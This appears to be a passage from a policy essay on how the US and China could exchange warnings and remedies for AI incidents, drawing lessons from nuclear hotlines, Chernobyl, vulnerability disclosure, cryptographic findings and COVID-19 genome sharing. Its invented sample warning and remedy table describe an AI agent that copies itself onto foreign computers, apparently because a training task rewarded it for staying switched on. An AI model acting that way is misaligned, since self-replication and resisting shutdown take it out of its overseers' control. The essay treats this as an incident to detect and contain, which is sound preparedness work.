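These proposals fit together fairly well, since a line needs a threshold and a forum could negotiate one. They differ mainly on military AI. If a drone's software fails near Taiwan, the officers involved would need to talk, so Godek and Elmgren have reason to include them. But Elmgren and Koh expect military institutions to be especially sensitive to political shocks. If the line included those officers, a quarrel over Taiwan could also block warnings about a runaway commercial agent.

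For the United States, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs a centre for exchanging nuclear notices with Moscow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would supply the engineers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has direct access to senior leaders. These are reasonable choices, but the US Treasury has led the talks so far, and other agencies will find it hard to take over from its secretary, Scott Bessent, who is close to the president.

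A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, and neither side can accuse the other of breaking it. But because neither side has to report anything, it does little to correct the sender's bias towards silence. Elmgren and Koh rely on both governments feeling threatened by the same things, such as theft by criminals or loss of control. They also want regular exchanges between emergencies, and the testing practices in Bessent's speech could help with these. Officials who discuss evaluations every month will at least know how to reach each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, would begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he thinks distrust could hold back even that.

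None of the three designs can make a company look at its own records. Elmgren and Koh admit that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but they would start work on the channel anyway because better reporting may take too long to develop.

### A sample message

Existing templates, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, are mainly for describing and comparing incidents, but a duty officer needs something shorter. The following message describes an invented incident.

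| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Real event, not an exercise. First warning, number 7 |
| Times (UTC) | Began by March 1. Detected March 3, 04:10. Sent March 3, 06:30 |
| Sender | Name and direct number of the duty officer, and a code that proves the message is genuine |
| What happened | An AI agent copied itself, without instructions, to computers its developer does not control |
| System | A commercial agent; names of the developer and model; weights not public |
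| Location | One data centre in your country and one in a third country, addresses attached |
| Confirmed | Two copies are running |
| Suspected | A third copy may exist. No known damage |
| Likely cause | Malfunction. No government ordered or directed this activity |
| Action so far | The developer has shut down the original. The copies are still running |
| Request | Isolate the listed machines and preserve their records |
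| Handling | For incident responders only. Joint public statement proposed for March 5 |
| Next update | March 3, 12:30, or earlier if anything changes |

The separate fields for confirmed and suspected facts let the sender warn early without overstating what it knows. The sentence about governments addresses LaRoche's fear of mistaking an accident for an attack, although the recipient has only the sender's word for it. The message leaves out how the agent copied itself, which the recipient doesn't need to know to isolate the machines, but an engineer who wants to prevent a recurrence will have to ask for that information.

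### Hotlines that worked and hotlines that rang

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. The following year, the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text by teleprinter rather than voice, and each side wrote in its own language so that nobody had to interpret under pressure. Operators tested the line every hour, and the Americans used passages of literature as test messages.

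The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the American and Soviet governments exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI channel would similarly have to explain something alarming before the other side draws its own conclusion. In 1971 the two countries went further and promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.

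The United States has had less success calling Beijing. Elmgren and Koh report that China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have their own telephone link, but a call requires 48 hours' notice. China left that link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States.

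This record counts against each of the American-Chinese designs. Civilian control offers only limited protection, since China suspended climate talks as well over Pelosi's visit. It also cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren take as their model, and they did not resume until April 2024. The agreement had not prevented the Hainan collision either. Its supporters can fairly reply that the meetings have continued, with interruptions, for more than 25 years.

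A written warning would be more likely to get through than a telephone call. An official who answers the phone in a crisis has to respond, and may be afraid to do so without instructions from superiors. The same official can pass a written message about a faulty model to an engineer without committing anyone to anything. The governments could authorise their technical staff in advance to confirm receipt and answer factual questions, even when they have suspended all other contact.

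### What changed after Chernobyl

Early on April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities evacuated the nearest town the next afternoon but told no foreign government. On the morning of April 28, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination on a worker's shoes, and the Swedes soon worked out that it had come from the east. When Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about it, Soviet officials denied knowing of an accident. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences about the accident.

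In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and surprisingly open account of the accident. They put most of the blame on the plant's operators, and an international panel did not give more weight to the reactor's faulty design until 1992. A government that finally admits an accident may still be wrong, or not fully open, about its cause.

Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions on September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One of them, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, came into force a month later. It covers accidents that have released radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the agency, and give the time, place and nature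 of the accident. It must then send other available facts, including the presumed cause, the likely course of the release and the protective measures it has taken. Every member also names a contact point, which must be available around the clock.

An AI agreement could copy most of the convention. The convention's threshold for notification doesn't require confirmed harm, and the first message can be short because the details follow. It also calls for weather forecasts to predict where radioactive material will spread, and an AI warning could similarly list the networks a runaway agent can reach. The convention and the international rules on disease notification are binding, but the channel that Elmgren and Koh propose is not.

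A binding duty doesn't guarantee a warning, however. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no country ever reported an accident. The neighbours still knew that something had happened, because radiation sets off instruments in other countries, and a state that hides a nuclear accident has to expect to be found out. An AI agent loose on foreign computers may look like normal traffic or a human hacker, and Australia might never have heard of its own case if OpenAI had kept quiet. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore depend much more on the honesty of whoever holds the records than a duty to report nuclear accidents does.

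The second agreement, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, covers what happens after the warning. A country in trouble can ask any other member for help, directly or through the IAEA, and must specify what it needs. The countries it asks must promptly say whether they can provide it, but they may refuse. The country that asked stays in charge on its own territory, and the helpers must keep what they learn there confidential. The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 include a channel for reporting incidents but no procedure for requesting help.

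## Passing on the cause and the remedy

A country that receives a warning can isolate the machines it lists. To keep the trouble from starting again elsewhere, its engineers also need to know what caused it, which other models have the same fault, how to recognise an affected machine and which repair works. In the invented warning above, an AI agent had copied itself to data centres in two foreign countries. Those countries would next need something like this:

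| What they need | In this example | Who can supply it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs to look for | Files the agent leaves behind and addresses it contacts | The developer and the data centres | Hours |
| A stopgap | Revoking the passwords the agent uses | The developer or the data centres | Hours to days |
| A list of affected models | Other agents from the same training, including those that customers sell under their own names | The developer and its customers | Days |
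| A tested fix | A retrained agent, with test results | The developer, with a safety institute to check it | Days to months |
| The cause | A training task that rewarded the agent for staying switched on | The developer | Weeks or longer |

The times are rough estimates. Conveniently, the facts that help most on the first day reveal little about how the developer builds its models. Explaining the cause takes longest and reveals more, because the developer has to describe its training.

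The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that reporting deadlines which assume a company already knows the root cause lead to premature and unreliable reports. A developer could avoid this by reporting the signs of a problem at once and marking its first theory of the cause as a guess.

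Engineers who receive a list of signs may still struggle to use it. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. If a model has open weights, nobody can list the affected copies, because users alter them without telling the developer.

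Chatham House, a London policy institute, proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, hosted by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. Starting with allies is realistic, but such a team would have nobody to call if the faulty system came from a Chinese laboratory. Chatham House also recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali amendment to the ozone treaty, which the Americans had fully drafted years before other governments were ready to agree. Governments could prepare an agreement on AI assistance in the same way and borrow much of it from the 1986 nuclear convention.

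### What companies already exchange

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to a pilot for sharing safety information with each other. The pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies report weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A typical report describes a new way to get around a model's safeguards. Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents.

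The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures. The arrangement at least shows that close competitors will agree to this kind of exchange. However, all six companies have American owners and can sue each other, as Boeing and Airbus can, while suing a laboratory in Beijing would be much harder.

The Forum also says that if telling competitors about a weakness legally obliges a company to report it to a regulator, the company will share less. An exchange across borders would make this worse, because each country has its own reporting rules.

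### National emergency plans

China treats AI as a possible cause of disasters, and its standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, has written guidelines for responding to them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain how these fit into Chinese emergency law, which divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness
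2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

The guidelines, which TC260 issued in September 2025, cover ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Under them, companies should monitor their models continuously, act quickly when something goes wrong and review their own response afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues recommend adding frontier safety policies, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. The thresholds and precautions belong to the prevention phase, and regular testing against the thresholds belongs to the monitoring phase. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their approach therefore offers less to a country that is already dealing with an incident and needs a remedy.

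Such policies could still speed up help from abroad, because foreign engineers can learn from them which dangers a developer has tested for and which countermeasures it should have ready. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model policy in July 2025, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Chinese companies reveal less about their results. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published what it found.

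Western rules focus on reporting deadlines. The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These deadlines all concern notifying the authorities, so a developer can meet every one while foreign users of its model are still waiting for a fix.

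### How software makers disclose flaws

Software makers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When someone finds a security flaw, thousands of strangers need the remedy, and some of them would use the same information to attack the rest. The usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, works like this:

1. **Private report.** The finder tells the software's maker how to reproduce the flaw, and tells nobody else.
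2. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows agrees to stay silent until a set date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days, because a maker with unlimited time might never fix the flaw.
3. **Fix.** The maker writes and tests a repair. If the flaw affects several companies, they coordinate their repairs.
4. **Publication.** The makers release the fix, and the finder publishes the details, sometimes after a further delay so that users can install it.

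The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, tested this procedure severely. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can use them to work out passwords and other secrets. Together, the flaws affected most of the world's computers and phones.

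| Date | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Project Zero tells the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm | 0 |
| August 30 | The usual 90 days run out, but the embargo continues | 90 |
| December 26 | An AMD engineer explains publicly why AMD chips don't need a new Linux protection | 208 |
| January 2, 2018 | The news site The Register reports a serious flaw in Intel chips | 215 |
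| January 3 | An outside researcher reproduces an attack, and the companies publish | 216 |
| January 9 | The planned publication date | 222 |

The secret lasted seven months, until work on the repair revealed it. Linux developers work in public, so anyone could see them rushing to add a protection that slowed computers down. The AMD engineer's note then pointed to the cause by mentioning that processors run instructions early.

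Intel had to choose whom to tell during those months. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2018 that the customers who heard about the flaws before the US government included two Chinese companies, Lenovo and Alibaba. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited them, and Alibaba denied passing the information to Beijing. Intel's choice made technical sense, because companies that run or sell huge numbers of computers can test a fix and protect many people at once. An AI developer might face the same choice if a rival country's companies ran most of the copies of a faulty model.

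### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that make network products in China have had to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. They seldom have a fix by then. The same regulations forbid anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher may therefore tell Microsoft about an unpublished flaw in Windows, but not the American government or another foreign company with the same problem.

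In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered Log4Shell, a flaw in a free program used inside a vast number of other products, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

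Beijing presents the rule as defensive, but Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced how the ministry passes reports of flaws to bodies connected with China's intelligence service. An American company that tells a Chinese one about a flaw in a shared product should assume the Chinese state may learn of it within two days. The rule might also cover flaws in AI products.

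Microsoft had given selected security companies, including at least a dozen Chinese ones, early details of flaws so that their products could block attacks as soon as a fix came out. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The attacks began about a day before the first fix, which turned out to be incomplete. Microsoft blamed groups in China, and some security experts suspected a leak from the early-notice programme, though nobody has publicly proved one.

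Bloomberg reported the following month that Microsoft had changed the programme. Companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government now receive a general written description, at the same time as the fix, instead of sample attack code. Microsoft's Chinese customers can still install the fix on the same day as everyone else, so they lose little protection. AI developers could copy this arrangement by sending a fix and the signs of an attack to every country, but a working demonstration only to those they trust.

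### A fix reveals the flaw

Once a maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old one, see what changed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. Suppose that the share of computers still without the fix after t days is

e^(−t/30),

so that a computer waits 30 days on average. If attackers need ten days to turn the fix into an attack, 72% of computers are still exposed when they finish. If they need one day, 97% are. The 30 days are an assumption, but attackers are certainly getting faster. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* describes how AI makes it cheaper and quicker to find flaws and build attacks. AI can write fixes faster too, but a hospital may still have to wait for a quiet night to restart its computers.

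AI developers can repair a model more easily when they run it on their own computers, because they can replace it for every user at once. They lose this advantage once they release the weights. People who have the old weights can keep using them, or compare them with the repaired ones to see what changed. Sharing a rule that blocks a dangerous request would also reveal the request. To avoid this, a developer could share a small model trained to recognise the request, though a patient attacker could find out what it blocks by trying many requests.

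### The lattice papers

Two discoveries in cryptography became public within days of each other at the end of 2026. Anthropic published one in full, while governments and companies kept the details of the other secret.

The published results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is extremely hard, and designers of encryption use problems of this kind to protect messages. Two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices because a large quantum computer could break older methods such as RSA and elliptic curves.

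Unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on lattices with a certain regular structure, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). On November 30, Anthropic published papers describing the attack. Two weeks earlier, it had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. It also told the US government before publishing.

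The panel explained the danger in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The standards build their lattices from k blocks of size n. For a fixed number of blocks, the running time of the new attack grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is much slower than exponential growth. For example, if we ignore constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2^n from 2^256 to 2^512, but n^(log₂ n) only from 2^64 to 2^81.

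The attack doesn't threaten the standards, at least for now, because its constants are too large. The panel estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against their smallest versions, which makes it much slower than attacks cryptographers already knew. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so they don't depend on the kind of growth that the attack undermines. Ryan (2026) likewise explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. The panel still expects someone to improve the attack soon.

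It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level that each application can support, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one cryptographic method with another. It also recommended that AI laboratories report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried to break them. Reports of failed attacks help defenders everywhere and give attackers little useful information.

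NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster.

Anthropic had already published similar work in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The lattice results didn't either, so a two-week embargo was enough because nobody had to repair anything before publication.

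### The discoveries that stayed secret

On December 2, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American secrets, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

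Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and that the companies will not publish their methods.

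This case seems ideal for sharing a remedy without its cause, because the post-quantum standards were already public and anyone in Beijing or Tehran could adopt them without knowing what was wrong with the old methods. But the NSA's advice gave a strong hint about the cause. The agency told operators to remove certain methods, but suggested that larger versions of some older ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve for a while. A quantum computer would threaten those too, so the agency seemed to be responding to a different threat.

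On the day of the announcement, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed this. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed methods as broken, and that none of those methods was approved for those networks anyway. If Valsorda is right, China may have the same problem, because its SM2 standard also uses a 256-bit curve.

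A rival could start looking for the weakness within a day of the announcement, but the repair will take far longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems off the old methods in the first half of 2027, up to 210 days after the announcement. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, about 1,490 days after it. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so other laboratories may find the weakness before most of the world has replaced the old methods.

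Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but would not identify the algorithms, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Some companies received briefings too. Governments outside those channels had to guess from public hints.

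In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) thinks the secrecy is causing harm. People panic without solid facts, and replacing encryption in a rush can take important systems down. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. An agency that reads foreign messages may benefit from a flaw that endangers everyone else, which gives it a conflict of interest in deciding when to share the remedy. China's intelligence service has the same conflict under the 48-hour rule.

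The United States may tighten its control over such research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two unnamed people who described sweeping limits under consideration. According to Soghoian's summary of the original Reuters report, the NSA had already stopped the laboratories' work on cryptography and wanted security clearances and a "first look" at findings from any that continued. The agency denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A first look would give the US government a say in when other countries learn of a flaw.

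### Who gets the model that finds flaws

A developer can give other countries access to the model that finds the flaws, instead of passing on one fix at a time. Britain is the clearest example of a foreign government with early access in 2026. BISI notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos independently. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos, was also international, but the major participants that BISI lists, including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, are all American.

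Those companies can send fixes to customers everywhere, but they are less help to a ministry that runs custom software, because nobody outside the country will look for flaws in it. Early access has so far depended more on alliances and commercial importance than on need. That is understandable, since attackers could use the same model against the systems it helps to defend.

### Locks for an enemy's weapons

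Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons mentioned earlier, show what a country can give even an enemy. Early versions kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because he worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might use the weapons without permission. That December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to lock its weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

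In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this case with later ones and argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. The first locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets, and Soviet engineers could design their own version. Later locks were built into the warhead's design so that anyone who tried to bypass them would disable the weapon. To help another country install one, American experts would have had to discuss the inside of a warhead, and that country would have had to reveal the inside of its own.

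China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, and the United States refused. It also decided against giving them to Pakistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pakistan, for its part, feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. The United States instead spent about $100 million on equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its arsenal.

Russia received more help with complex technology. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in the early 1990s, and in 1994 their governments signed an agreement on exchanging information about warhead safety. Ding stresses such contacts because complex technology involves tacit knowledge, which experts learn through practice and find hard to write down. They pass it on by working together, which requires some trust.

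It is hard to say how much good the original gift did. The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to tightly control nuclear weapons and might have developed locks anyway. Better locks can also make a government more willing to keep its weapons ready for use, much as a promise of rescue can make AI developers less careful.

Some AI safety techniques, like the early locks, can be explained in a few sentences. For example, an engineer can explain that the off switch for an agent should be on a computer the agent can't reach, or that two people should have to approve any copying of a model's weights. The recipient can build its own version, so it doesn't have to trust foreign software, and the sender reveals nothing about its models.

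To retrain a particular agent so that it stops copying itself, engineers need its weights, its training records and a good understanding of why it misbehaved. The developer of a similar model might know which repairs had failed, but it could hardly explain them without describing its own training.

The comparison is imperfect because software, unlike a warhead lock, can carry a lot of expertise with it. A laboratory can download a rival's testing program and run it without understanding every line. But the recipient still has to check the program for a hidden way in, just as Pakistan worried about a hidden switch, and find out whether it works on a different model. American and Russian scientists took years to build the relationships that made harder exchanges possible. Engineers who first speak on the day an agent escapes will probably be limited to simpler exchanges.

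## What pandemics show about sharing results in an emergency

Disease outbreaks provide the fullest record of scientists sharing research across borders under time pressure. In January 2020, several Chinese laboratories had the genome of a new coronavirus, and scientists elsewhere needed it to develop tests and vaccines. The genome is about 30,000 letters long and fits in a small text file, but it took at least nine days for a usable copy to leave the country.

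### How the genome got out

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent samples from patients with an unusual pneumonia to commercial laboratories. One company had most of the genome by December 27, according to *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation in the Los Angeles Times. The next day, a Chinese virologist, Lili Ren, submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public database run by the American government. VOA News' *Chinese Researcher Submitted COVID Virus Sequence* reports that her entry lacked information required for publication. GenBank asked her for it, received no answer and removed the entry on January 16. The American government therefore held the sequence in a queue for routine quality checks for two weeks before the world saw it.

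A state laboratory in Wuhan finished its own sequence on January 2. By January 5, two more government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had done the same. But the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Commission officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and have four state laboratories confirm the result. The people the Associated Press interviewed also blamed competition within China's health system.

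Zhang published the sequence without permission on January 11, when an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, posted it for him in *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), which is dated January 10. The state laboratories published theirs on January 12. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* reports that on the same day officials ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" and gave no reason.

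| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Zhang's team publishes the genome | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and American government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
| February 7 | Moderna finishes the first batch for a trial | 27 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives the vaccine | 65 |
| May 29 | A larger trial begins | 139 |
| December 8 | Vaccination starts outside trials, with a different vaccine | 332 |

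Researchers could design a vaccine from the shared genome in two days because they had already done most of the work. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes their years of research on MERS, a related virus. Coronaviruses enter cells with a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. The researchers knew that two small substitutions would lock the MERS spike in that shape. Within a day of seeing the new genome, they made the same substitutions at positions 986 and 987, without further experiments.

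### What a few weeks cost

In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled how the pandemic would have gone if vaccination had begun 100 days after the virus's genome was published, 232 days earlier than it did. They estimated that this would have prevented about 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 5.76 million if governments had also used the vaccines to lift restrictions sooner.

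Spread evenly over the 232 days, these totals come to about 250,000 deaths for each week of delay, or 174,000 with the earlier lifting. At those rates, the nine days between January 2 and January 11 would have led to roughly 220,000 to 320,000 deaths, and a three-week delay to 520,000 to 750,000.

This estimate assumes that each day's delay in publishing the genome delayed vaccination by a full day, that every week mattered equally and that countries would have distributed the vaccines in the same way. The first assumption is probably too strong. The large trials could produce results only after enough participants had caught the virus, and infections surged in the autumn, so starting a week earlier might have brought the results forward by less than a week. The model also leaves out China, and part of its funding came from an organisation that promotes the 100-day goal. But even if the true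 toll was a tenth of the estimate, each week of delay led to about 20,000 deaths.

*Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* similarly uses a model to estimate that the city of Rio de Janeiro could have avoided about 15,000 deaths by starting vaccination ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster.

Testing also required the genome. Chinese data suggest that the outbreak grew 100 to 200 times larger between January 2 and January 30. If it grew at a constant rate, it became four to five times larger in the nine days before the genome was published. During those nine days, scientists in Thailand identified a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan, but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

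### What AI contributed

On March 5, DeepMind published its predicted protein structures, 54 days after the genome was published, and warned that nobody had confirmed them by experiment. Laboratory work later showed that at least one prediction, for a protein called ORF3a, was quite accurate. But the predictions came too late to affect the first vaccines, and the vaccine designers didn't need them because they worked on the spike protein, which an American laboratory had already mapped with an electron microscope.

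On March 16, 2020, the Allen Institute for AI, working with the White House and several other partners, released CORD-19, a free collection of coronavirus papers in a form that computers could search. It began with about 28,000 papers and had grown to more than a million by its last release in June 2022. Researchers built dozens of search tools on it, and NIST ran a contest to compare them. The contest measured whether the tools found relevant papers, but it is harder to establish whether any patient benefited.

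Models for diagnosing patients did much worse. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Michael Roberts and colleagues, 2021) searched through 2,212 papers about detecting the disease in chest scans or predicting its course from them. It examined 62 in detail and found no model fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their scans of healthy lungs from small children and their scans of infected lungs from adults, so a model could score well by recognising children. Others had combined public collections that contained the same images, and so tested their models on scans used to train them. Laure Wynants and colleagues, in an early 2021 update of their *BMJ* review, considered only two of 232 models promising.

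These developers shared their models freely, but hospitals had shared too little well-documented data for anyone to build good ones. An AI developer that receives a rival's safety fix in an emergency would face a similar risk. A fix that passes all of its developer's tests may fail on another company's model, so the sender should say what it tested the fix on.

AI tools did better when someone could check them against new cases. In February 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and suggested in *The Lancet* that doctors try baricitinib, an arthritis medicine. In a British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, reported two years later, 12% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not. In summer 2020, researchers at American universities built a system called Eva, which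 chose which travellers Greece should test at its borders. It found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have.

Weather forecasting provides a more recent case. In June 2025, Google DeepMind began publishing an AI model's forecasts of tropical storms, and the US National Hurricane Center used them during that year's Atlantic season. In a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, the model's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by about 300 kilometres on average, compared with about 670 for the main American weather model. The comparison measured only accuracy, and the number of lives saved also depends on whether people leave in time. The forecasters needed only the model's output, so Google could help them without giving anyone its weights.

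### A duty to report within a day

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. To decide whether an event qualifies, officials answer four questions:

- Could it seriously harm public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
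- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of a health event if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported. Officials don't have to wait for confirmed harm abroad, which is also true of the AI thresholds that Gomez and Machado propose.

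The 24 hours start when officials finish their assessment, so a government that assesses slowly can report late without missing the deadline. The regulations therefore allow WHO to act on news from other sources. On December 31, 2019, its staff noticed an online report of the pneumonia in Wuhan, and the next day they asked China about it. Governments must give a first answer to such a question within 24 hours, but China did not reply until January 3.

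WHO could do little about the delays that followed. It has no power to enforce the regulations, and its officials complained privately that China was withholding details while technically meeting its obligations. In public they praised Beijing, probably hoping to get more information. An agency that depends on a government for data can't easily criticise that government, and an international office for AI incidents would have the same problem with the leading laboratories.

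### South Africa reports Omicron

On November 24, 2021, South Africa told WHO about a heavily mutated variant of the coronavirus. South African scientists had found it quickly because the country had an excellent sequencing network. A day later, Britain announced it would stop flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry said the restrictions were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

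Governments had a reason to restrict travel quickly, because delaying Omicron by even a few days would let them give more people booster doses. But Dutch officials then found the variant in samples from November 19 and 23, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Tulio de Oliveira, a leader of the sequencing network, warned that the grounding of flights could cause his laboratories to run out of the chemicals they needed to study the variant. Britain dropped its travel restrictions in mid-December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

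The regulations require such measures to be based on scientific evidence and to restrict travel no more than necessary. They include no penalty for a country that ignores these requirements and no compensation for the country that reported.

In the earlier example, the sender stayed silent until the chance of danger exceeded 20%. If it also expects a ban that harms it twice as much as the warning itself, it stays silent until the chance exceeds 60%.

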